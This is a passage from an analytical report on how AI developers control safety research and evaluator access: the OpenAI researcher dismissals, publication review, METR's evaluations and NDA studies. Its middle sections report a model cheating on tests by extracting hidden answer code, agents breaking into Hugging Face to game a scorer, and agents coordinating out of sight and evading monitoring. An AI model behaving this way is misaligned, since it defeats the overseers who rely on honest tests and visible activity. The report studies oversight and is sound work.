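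After a week of silence, the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety. They published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what they had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

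The two accounts compare as follows:

| Subject | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes it was "prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term interests | They broke rules on sensitive information, and raising concerns was not the reason |
| Contact with METR | It was Korbak's job, and he tried to follow the policies in force at the time | Has not publicly tied the dismissals to METR |
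| Balesni's work with other companies | He told his managers, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | No specific public answer |
| An executive's email | Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | No specific public answer |
| A press article about Astra | None of them was the source | Has not publicly accused them of being the source |
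| A board-level memo | They had heard rumours about it, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them | No specific public answer |
| Outside safety auditors | They fear OpenAI will use the dismissals as a pretext to cut back | Is "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors |
| Monitoring of AI models | Developers should not make their models any harder to monitor | Agrees that the whole industry, including OpenAI, has to commit to this |

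The two sides nearly agree on the last two subjects. On the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI has mostly issued a general denial, while the researchers have answered particular accusations. That makes their letter more informative, but they chose which accusations to answer. OpenAI says the researchers have not disclosed everything, and outsiders cannot check this.

The dispute over METR is the most important for other safety staff. Suppose OpenAI employed the engineer with the unpublished second run and assigned her to help an external evaluator. She tells the evaluator about the second run because the published figure is hard to interpret without it. Her instructions determine whether she has done her job or leaked a secret. If nobody wrote them down, she and her managers may sincerely disagree about what she was allowed to say.

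Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI calls the policies clear. A dated copy of the policies, along with the instructions Korbak received, would probably show who is right, and OpenAI could publish both without revealing what he told METR.

It is unclear whether METR had anything to do with the company's decision. An early AFP report in The Straits Times listed work with an external evaluator among the alleged violations. But the OpenAI statement it quotes mentions no such organisation, and when Forlini asked the company for an explanation, it cited a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR. Korbak's account of what he heard in the meeting is the only direct evidence of a link. He has an obvious interest in the answer, and no document has appeared to support or contradict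 him.

OpenAI could be right even if Balesni's account is accurate. The executives who supported an effort to get several companies to cooperate may not have approved every document he shared. He says he removed sensitive details, but a company may disagree with an employee about what is sensitive, especially when the recipients work for competitors. However, if he checked in with his managers throughout, as he says, they had chances to tell him to stop.

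The accusation against Wang differs in that it did not involve outsiders. She says OpenAI's IT department failed to remove her access to the executive's inbox when she asked, and that messages from it appeared among her own. There should be records of both her request and her report to the executive. If those records match her account, opening one message by mistake would be a surprisingly minor reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI may have found something more serious, but it has not said so specifically.

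The article, which The Information published on 1 September, reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra. The three write that they had no reason to leak the information because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. This is plausible but not conclusive, since people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their cause. OpenAI may have begun looking at how its safety staff handled information because it was searching for the source. An investigation that began for a legitimate reason could have found real violations by people who had leaked nothing to the press. The company has not said how its investigation started.

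### The Signal messages

On 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to a summary by EconoTimes. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved way to communicate, but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

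The use of disappearing messages strengthens OpenAI's case somewhat, because an employer that has to protect secrets needs to know what its staff tell outsiders, and such messages make that impossible to check afterwards. The finding also fits the company's first statement, which referred to handling information outside its procedures, so it may be a detail of the original accusation rather than a new one.

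But people use disappearing messages for many reasons, including ordinary privacy, and using them does not show that anyone sent confidential information. Much depends on how many other OpenAI employees discuss work on Signal and what happened to them. If the practice was common and the company had ignored it, these dismissals would start to resemble that of Omar Shafey, whom the Florida Department of Health fired over a $12.50 overcharge. If OpenAI had warned people to stop and these researchers carried on, the company would have a much better case.

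EconoTimes reported on 23 October that OpenAI had still not publicly described the conduct or the information involved. The company had promised details of its contracts with outside assessors but had given no date. None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or a formal complaint by the three. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the dismissals became public. It is unclear whether the investigation will cover how either company treats its staff.

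The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to press reports, its reply of 9 October contained no such rules. Clear rules would help even if the dismissals were justified. Without them, a colleague who wants to avoid being dismissed does not know whether to stop using Signal, talking to METR or criticising the company, and may decide to stop all three. Wang gave the broadest warning, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The uncertainty the three researchers describe is real, although they have an interest in presenting its effect as severe.

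### Applying the tests for suppression

In the October case, public criticism was probably not enough to get someone fired from OpenAI. The timing alone would suggest retaliation, because OpenAI fired Korbak about three weeks after he wrote that he was glad to be allowed to criticise it. But many of his colleagues had also warned about AI or signed the petition that month, and even if all three dismissed researchers were among the 394 signatories, they made up less than 1 per cent of the group.

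A better comparison would be with other staff who dealt closely with outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but the number of employees who did is not public. OpenAI dismissed a fifth of them if there were ten, and 1 per cent if there were 200. The double standard test would also require knowing whether anyone else communicated with METR in the same way and kept their job, which is not known.

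The tolerance of public warnings and the dismissals over information are both consistent with Achiam's red line. On this reading, OpenAI lets its staff express alarming opinions but strictly enforces its rules on confidential material. But an employer trying to suppress inconvenient research could behave in the same way. It would have little reason to punish general statements about extinction, and good reason to stop people from giving outsiders the evidence to check its safety claims. Under either explanation, someone like Balesni could safely post about extinction and still get into trouble for sharing a document.

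Aschenbrenner's case fits the more innocent explanation less well. By his account, his worst offence was writing to the board, which any confidentiality rule should allow. OpenAI also accused the safety researchers it dismissed later of mishandling information they had shared with outsiders, and this similarity is some reason to examine the company's explanation more closely. But two episodes more than two years apart do not establish a policy. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they are more likely to break a rule about it.

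The way OpenAI dismissed the three is weak evidence about why it dismissed them. A company that believed an employee had mishandled secrets might well take their badge immediately, to keep them from copying anything else. OpenAI also publicly praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", as quoted by BNN Bloomberg, but this is equally weak evidence because it would be prudent to say so whether or not it was true.

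Of these cases, Aschenbrenner's would be the clearest example of suppression if his account is accurate, but OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Public evidence does not settle that dispute or the executive's case. The October dismissals are also unresolved, and OpenAI could have been right about Balesni's documents but wrong about Wang's email. There is no evidence that Coxon, Hubinger or the signatories were punished, though quiet penalties would be hard to see.

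METR is one of the few outside organisations that could help resolve the October case, because it knows what Korbak told it and may know what OpenAI had authorised him to say. But developers set the terms on which evaluators work with their models and staff, so METR would risk its future access by publicly contradicting OpenAI about a former employee.

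## Do AI developers restrict research and outside access to evidence?

Like METR, most people who check AI developers' claims need the developer's permission to see evidence about an unreleased model, and they usually have to show the developer their results before publishing. The developer's own researchers work under similar conditions. The academic record suggested that control of data would matter more than bans on opinion, and these arrangements are a good way to test that.

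### Publication review inside a company

A university scientist can usually send a finished paper straight to a journal, but a researcher at a company normally has to clear it with her employer first. The company's reviewers may legitimately look for trade secrets, patentable inventions, customers' personal data or instructions that would help criminals. But they can also consider whether the paper would embarrass the company, and they don't have to tell the author which concern decided the matter.

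Suppose the engineer who distrusts the 98 per cent figure submits a paper that repeats the test with rephrased requests. One reviewer asks her to remove the exact wording of the requests because some of them got past the model's safeguards. That is sensible, but it prevents readers from repeating her test. Another reviewer asks her to test three more models, which might improve the paper or might only delay it until the company has replaced the model she criticised. Sponsors of some Danish drug trials could also delay papers by demanding new analyses.

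A company's internal review of research can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose its researchers write ten favourable papers about its product and ten unfavourable ones. If the reviewers approve nine of the favourable papers and four of the unfavourable ones, readers will see 13 papers, 69 per cent of them favourable. Nobody outside the company could detect this without a list of the unpublished papers.

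### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 because he was frustrated by limits on what he could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by WIRED, he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left in recent months. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred positive findings. One such finding was that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

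Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had apologised for OpenAI's exit papers a year earlier, replied in an internal message that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He presumably meant that a company whose product may put people out of work should help to solve the problem as well as report it. This is a fair point about what OpenAI should do, but a weak reason to hold back a finding. Governments and workers may need to know about job losses before OpenAI has a solution, and OpenAI would decide when the solution was ready.

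OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since it hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. That expansion would not contradict Cunningham, since a growing team can publish more papers while avoiding certain subjects.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, lends Cunningham some support. When he left in October 2024, he complained that he could no longer easily publish on every subject he cared about. He worked in a different area and left a year before Cunningham, so he was not simply repeating Cunningham's complaint. But people who leave over publication limits are not a fair sample of a company's researchers, and in eWeek's account neither man identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. A list of the papers that the economics team proposed, with the reviewers' comments on each, would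 show whether the reviewers treated unfavourable results more harshly.

eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. But an executive who makes a gloomy forecast has chosen to make it, which reveals little about whether his staff can publish a gloomy result he dislikes. Some people also think such warnings serve Anthropic's interests. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would favour it.

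A company can also restrict research by shrinking the team that does it, without blocking any papers. Platformer describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealistic staff to guard against harm, gradually withdraws their funding, and dissolves the team after somebody complains publicly. According to Platformer, a variation on this happened to Google's AI ethics team after the company fired Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google had begun over a research paper. This could be what Brian Martin calls indirect suppression, but companies also cut teams to save money, and Platformer offers a general impression rather than a comparison with other teams' budgets.

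### What an evaluator needs to see

OpenAI has set a useful standard for its own safety claims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A developer that published the 98 per cent figure under this standard would also have to say that its testers sent each request only once.

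A claim can meet that standard and still be false. To check it, an external evaluator needs several things from the developer:

- The evaluator needs the version of the model that the claim is about, because developers keep changing a model during training, and a newer version may behave differently.
- Logs of the original tests would show whether the developer left out an inconvenient run.
- The model's reasoning traces, or chain of thought, can show whether it refused a request because the request was dangerous or because it recognised a test.
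- Staff can tell the evaluator which logs to ask for. Someone who has never heard of the second run will not know to request it.
- Freedom to publish determines whether anyone else learns the result.

The developer controls the first four outright. It also controls much of the fifth, because it can require a confidentiality agreement before providing the rest.

Investigating why a model misbehaved requires more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that investigators be able to rerun every model involved in an incident and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would require retraining at least part of the model, which an outsider could hardly do without the developer's computers.

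Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

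METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety practices.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

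| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Someone who received only the final scores, without a record of how the model reached them, might have accepted the figure of 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. METR therefore had to take some of OpenAI's evidence on trust, even though it could test the model itself.

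METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. A lawyer might reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but the communications team's involvement is harder to justify because its job is to protect the company's reputation. METR says both sides informally understood that the review covered only confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But it warned readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the test as formal oversight.

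OpenAI's unused right resembles the vetoes in the Danish drug trial protocols, except that METR disclosed it, while the published trial reports never mentioned the vetoes. METR has been cautious about its role for some time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and says nobody should call them audits.

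Confidentiality also limits how far evaluators can check each other. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer's secrets and makes the developer more likely to grant access again. But a METR colleague who might have spotted a mistake may not know that the test took place.

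In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But about two weeks later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. METR had warned that tests before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. METR based its reassurance on incidents OpenAI had found and chosen to share, so it could not account for those the company had missed.

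### The limits of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, got much more evidence for their investigation of that break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including raw chains of thought, and let them speak to staff. METR thanked the company for setting "an excellent precedent".

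The access changed the public account of the attack. Early reports, including The Decoder's, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The investigators also found that 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Without OpenAI's transcripts, outsiders would have struggled to establish any of this.

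But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had limited the dates and whether it had refused the investigators anything. The letter also cites other researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI's agents to communicate over several weeks. If those researchers are right, the week OpenAI chose left out a substantial part of what happened.

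The narrow dates may have had a practical reason. METR had said that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR and Redwood published 91 pages about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI's own report covers a longer period, but readers have to trust OpenAI's choice of what to include. The company could address the suspicion by giving the same investigators the earlier transcripts now.

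The German website is some evidence against the prediction that control of data matters most, because researchers found the posts without OpenAI's help. But they were lucky that the agents had left traces in public, and the posts alone did not reveal the agents' private reasoning or the instructions OpenAI had given them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, pointed out that the investigators who did have that evidence had examined it "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

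### Altman's promise and the November pilots

In September, Altman promised outsiders employee-like access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give outsiders more access than they had before, but considerably less than Altman promised.

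Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the company's control over them.

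The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms at length. Together with Transluce's account, they show what the evaluators can use:

| Evidence | What OpenAI's terms allow |
|---|---|
| Model versions | METR can sample versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Test logs | Transluce can read selected tests, many transcripts and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases |
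| Reasoning traces | Transluce can read raw chains of thought |
| Staff contact | Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal |

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI and wants to tell Apollo about the second run. If she is not on the approved list and contacts Apollo herself, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her managers could then learn that she had approached an evaluator. Even if she is on the list, Apollo cannot publish the 60 per cent figure until OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the logs.

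If OpenAI refused to confirm the figure, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and will send an unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. These rights matter because readers can draw conclusions from knowing that evidence was withheld. People who signed OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 had no such right, because they had promised to keep the terms secret.

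The rule about internal models is more restrictive. If the company never releases the model behind the 98 per cent figure, Transluce could confirm the engineer's suspicion and tell the committee, but not the public. The public would hear less about internal models than about released ones, even though some internal models are among the most important. Developers use them for their own research long before customers see them, and an internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face.

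Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no set standards yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said they were getting the tools and models most important for testing safety claims.

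Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he points out that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He fears that the company is retreating from that pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

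Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR after dismissing them, but OpenAI still plans two assessments with METR and will let METR set its own priorities within the first. They also feared that the access would be narrower than Altman promised. It is, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason. Companies often start with a small pilot when they let outsiders handle valuable secrets.

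Anthropic moved sooner, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes this as employee-level access. But Anthropic, too, can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, so evaluators at either company may be unable to publish everything they see.

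Developers have also let evaluators publish unflattering results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In it, METR described 44 cases of agents knowingly doing something their users did not want. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it disclosed. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR made public. A company trying to hide every weakness would not have agreed to either exercise, but both were voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could decline next time.

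### Why outsiders can rarely repeat a test

Betty Dong tested thyroid tablets that were already on the market, so a scientist who doubted her result could have bought the same tablets and run another trial, at considerable expense. An outsider who doubts a developer's claim about an unreleased model can criticise the method but cannot repeat the test, because the developer has the only copies of the model.

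Releasing the model solves only part of the problem. OpenAI says it gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 to test, and an early version may not behave like the one customers receive. The public version may also have extra safeguards, and its users may not see its full reasoning. If a critic gets a different result, the company can reply that she tested a different system, and she may have no way to show that the difference doesn't matter. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's access to Anthropic that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter.

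A drug company that owns the data from a trial has similar power over what readers learn, but doctors such as Nancy Olivieri see the patients and may still be treating them after falling out with the sponsor. AI developers usually run their internal tests on their own computers, so the logs may exist nowhere else, and an engineer who resigns loses access to them.

Apotex's control over the supply of deferiprone is a closer parallel. When Apotex withdrew the drug, it ended a trial that no one else could continue. An AI developer could stop an evaluation just as abruptly by withdrawing access to the model, but the damage would be less lasting if the developer kept the model and the logs. Testers could start again later, whereas restarting a drug trial could mean recruiting new patients and waiting years for effects on their organs to appear.

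That also makes it much easier for an AI developer to let someone check its work. The developer can copy test logs in minutes and run the same requests again within days, perhaps for several evaluators at once. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to choose those evaluators carefully and keep some details private, but not to let the developer alone decide which questions they may ask. Transluce was due to begin six weeks at OpenAI in early December 2026, and its list of refused requests should show how OpenAI makes those decisions.

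## Do silence clauses measurably change what people say?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Sofia Liguori spoke publicly, so we can learn little from their stories about people whom a contract kept quiet. Measuring that silence requires comparing what people say while a clause applies with what similar people say when it doesn't. The best comparisons come from outside AI, because three American states weakened confidentiality agreements while most others did not.

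### Three state laws and millions of employer reviews

After the #MeToo movement drew attention to agreements that hid sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using employment contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. California's law covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to agreements people had already signed. The other two covered discrimination, harassment and retaliation. All three still protected trade secrets.

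Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used these laws to find out whether workers had been holding back. Their main analysis covered about 3.7 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its pros and cons. They counted confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses together as "broad NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements), because employers often combine the two.

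The study compared ratings in three ways at once: before and after each law, between industries that use many NDAs and those that use fewer, and between states with and without the laws. A comparison between states alone would have been misleading because the three states also introduced other measures against harassment, such as new training, which may have improved workplaces. The figures on NDA use came from a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers and ranged from 41 per cent of workers in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services.

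Suppose that after a state passes its law, ratings there fall by 0.10 stars in the industries with the most NDAs and by 0.02 stars in those with the fewest. Training rules that affect every industry equally cannot explain this gap of 0.08 stars. If the gap in other states is 0.03 stars, a national trend probably explains that much, and the remaining 0.05 is the law's estimated effect.

The actual estimate was larger, a fall of about 0.16 stars from an average of roughly 3.5, or just under 5 per cent, in an industry with average NDA use. A revised version of the study, published in 2026, puts the fall at about 6 per cent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) from the Upjohn Institute, which employs Sojourner. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "cons" and no more under "pros". Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. In the 2022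 draft, about 19 reviews in 1,000 mentioned harassment, so a rise of that size means four or five more per 1,000.

Reviewers' behaviour makes it less likely that ratings fell because workplaces got worse. Glassdoor lets people leave out their job title, which makes them harder to identify. The share of negative reviewers who hid their title fell by almost 4 percentage points, from an average of 16 per cent. Workers who had merely become unhappier would have had no reason to become less careful. Glassdoor had changed its review form shortly before California's law took effect, and hiding a title became less common everywhere. Sockin and colleagues found a similar shift in states without new laws, so comparing against those states should remove most of the form's effect.

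The laws were only part of the cause. Newspapers wrote much more about NDAs in the months before each law took effect. When the researchers accounted for this coverage, the laws' estimated effect on ratings shrank by a fifth and their effect on hidden job titles by about a quarter. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the first law, had a similar but temporary effect on reviews. Publicity can apparently make people more willing to speak for a while even if their contracts have not changed.

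These figures cannot show how many safety warnings a non-disparagement clause suppresses. The laws concerned unlawful conduct at work, and a misleading safety claim may break no law. They also still let employers protect trade secrets, and a developer might argue that the engineer's unpublished second run is a trade secret. The study counted both kinds of clause together, so we cannot tell which of them kept people quiet.

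The effect might also be much larger or smaller for her. Someone who leaves a bad review of a large retailer is one of thousands of possible authors, while only a few people could have written a detailed criticism of the 98 per cent figure. She therefore has more to fear from a lawsuit, so removing the clause might matter more to her. But she also has more to fear from her managers and future employers, which removing the clause would not change.

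### Journalists and safety inspectors

A warning about AI is more likely to reach the public through a journalist than through an employer review. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examined press coverage of 2,293 American companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three laws, companies based in the states that passed them received about 0.24 more articles per quarter than comparable companies elsewhere, or roughly one extra article per company per year. The average was 3.9 articles per quarter.

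The extra articles covered topics such as lawsuits and corporate responsibility, and they were more negative in tone. Financial coverage did not change, as expected if the laws caused the increase, because they did not allow anyone to disclose trade secrets. The researchers also searched the articles' text and found that journalists cited employees or anonymous sources more often, particularly in stories about legal issues.

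Companies with large workforces accounted for the increase. Holstead and colleagues suggest that a leak is harder to trace when more people know the information. If so, such a law would help a small team testing an unreleased model less than it would help the staff of a large company who all know about the same problem.

This study is weaker than the one on reviews because it has only one year of data from before California's law. Californian companies may also have attracted more critical coverage in those years for unrelated reasons. The researchers compared companies within the same industry, which helps, but a famous technology company in California may still differ from a less famous one in Texas.

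The closest evidence on safety warnings comes from research on workplace inspections. Sockin and colleagues estimated that inspections prompted by complaints to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rose by 43 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change, and the pandemic had given workers new things to complain about. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a statistically significant increase in inspections prompted by whistleblowers. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that workplaces became safer after states limited NDAs.

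Together these results suggest that silence clauses can hide physical dangers as well as harassment. Several of the studies rely on the same few laws, though, so the results are less independent than they look. A complaint about a missing guardrail is also easier to check than a claim that an AI safety test was misleading, because an OSHA inspector can go and look at the guardrail, while an outsider needs the developer's logs to check the test.

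### Contract terms that work without a court

The laws in these studies changed what employers could enforce. Google only promised not to enforce its clause against former staff, and the wording stayed in the old contracts. Research on noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to join or start a rival company, gives some idea of how much unenforceable wording matters.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) draws on a survey of 11,500 American workers. People with noncompetes changed jobs less often, even in states that do not enforce them. They received about as many job offers as other workers but often cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor, especially if they thought a lawsuit was likely.

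*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable. Their beliefs had very little to do with the law where they lived. About 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes thought they were enforceable, and so did about 70 per cent in states that do not, according to a review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

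These mistakes can last because people who think they cannot join a competitor look less hard for a job with one, so they never meet a recruiter who might correct them. Employers may also reinforce the mistakes. Of the people with an offer from a competitor and an unenforceable noncompete, 71 per cent had received a reminder about the noncompete from their employer, about 40 percentage points more than similar employees with other noncompetes.

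Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what people believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions about taking a new job. Some may have doubted what they were told. Others may have worried about their reputation or disliked breaking a promise, whatever a court would say.

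In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr randomly included or omitted noncompetes in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters at two finance firms. Randomization separates the effect of a clause from the effect of the kind of person who signs one, which a survey cannot fully do. Removing the clause increased movement between the competing firms by 36 to 52 per cent. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended.

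British staff at Google DeepMind also seem to have been unaware of their silence clauses until October 2026. The Glassdoor study recounts how Pariss Athena, a former intern at a large technology company, went on a podcast and described the racism she had experienced at the company. Almost immediately after the episode appeared, she remembered that she was under an NDA and asked the host to take the episode down. The NDA had not restrained her until then, and the company did not have to do anything for it to take effect.

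Google's promise might reassure people more than a researcher's explanation of the law, because Google is the only party likely to sue. But it cannot help former employees who have not heard about it, or those who would keep their word anyway. Noncompetes restrict where people work, and people may give up a critical blog post more readily than a better-paid job, so an unenforceable non-disparagement clause could have a larger effect than an unenforceable noncompete. None of these studies tests that.

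### Silence without any contract

Removing a clause may still leave people reluctant to speak. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied American scientists after critics publicly attacked their grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as "a waste of taxpayer money". The NIH defended every grant, and none of the scientists lost funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of them and collected 82 survey responses.

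About half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. This may have been mostly cosmetic, since they could describe the same study in blander language. But a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research, and four had moved to more secure jobs, either outside academia or with a guaranteed salary.

Kempner had no comparison group of scientists whose grants nobody had attacked, some of whom would also have changed topics or jobs over the same period. Scientists who felt hurt by the episode may also have been more willing to answer. Still, the respondents themselves linked these changes to the controversy, and they made the changes even though their funder had backed them. Staff at an AI developer might therefore remain cautious even after it deletes its non-disparagement clause and promises not to retaliate, particularly if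 they have watched a colleague get into trouble.

### OpenAI's release of its former staff

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses at almost the same time. If the clauses had been the main reason they kept quiet, many more of them should have criticised the company afterwards.

The public list in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* offers a rough way to check whether silence clauses change what people say. By early June 2024, its compilers had identified more than 500 former employees who might have signed the exit agreement, and only five who had publicly reported their release. The people whose status they could not confirm included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Both worked for governments that wanted independent judgements of companies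 like OpenAI.

Neither number in "five out of 500" is reliable, though the proportion is striking. Some of the 500 had never signed anything. Three people in AI policy and evaluation said they hadn't, and the compilers removed them from their list of possible signatories. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was not under the agreement either.

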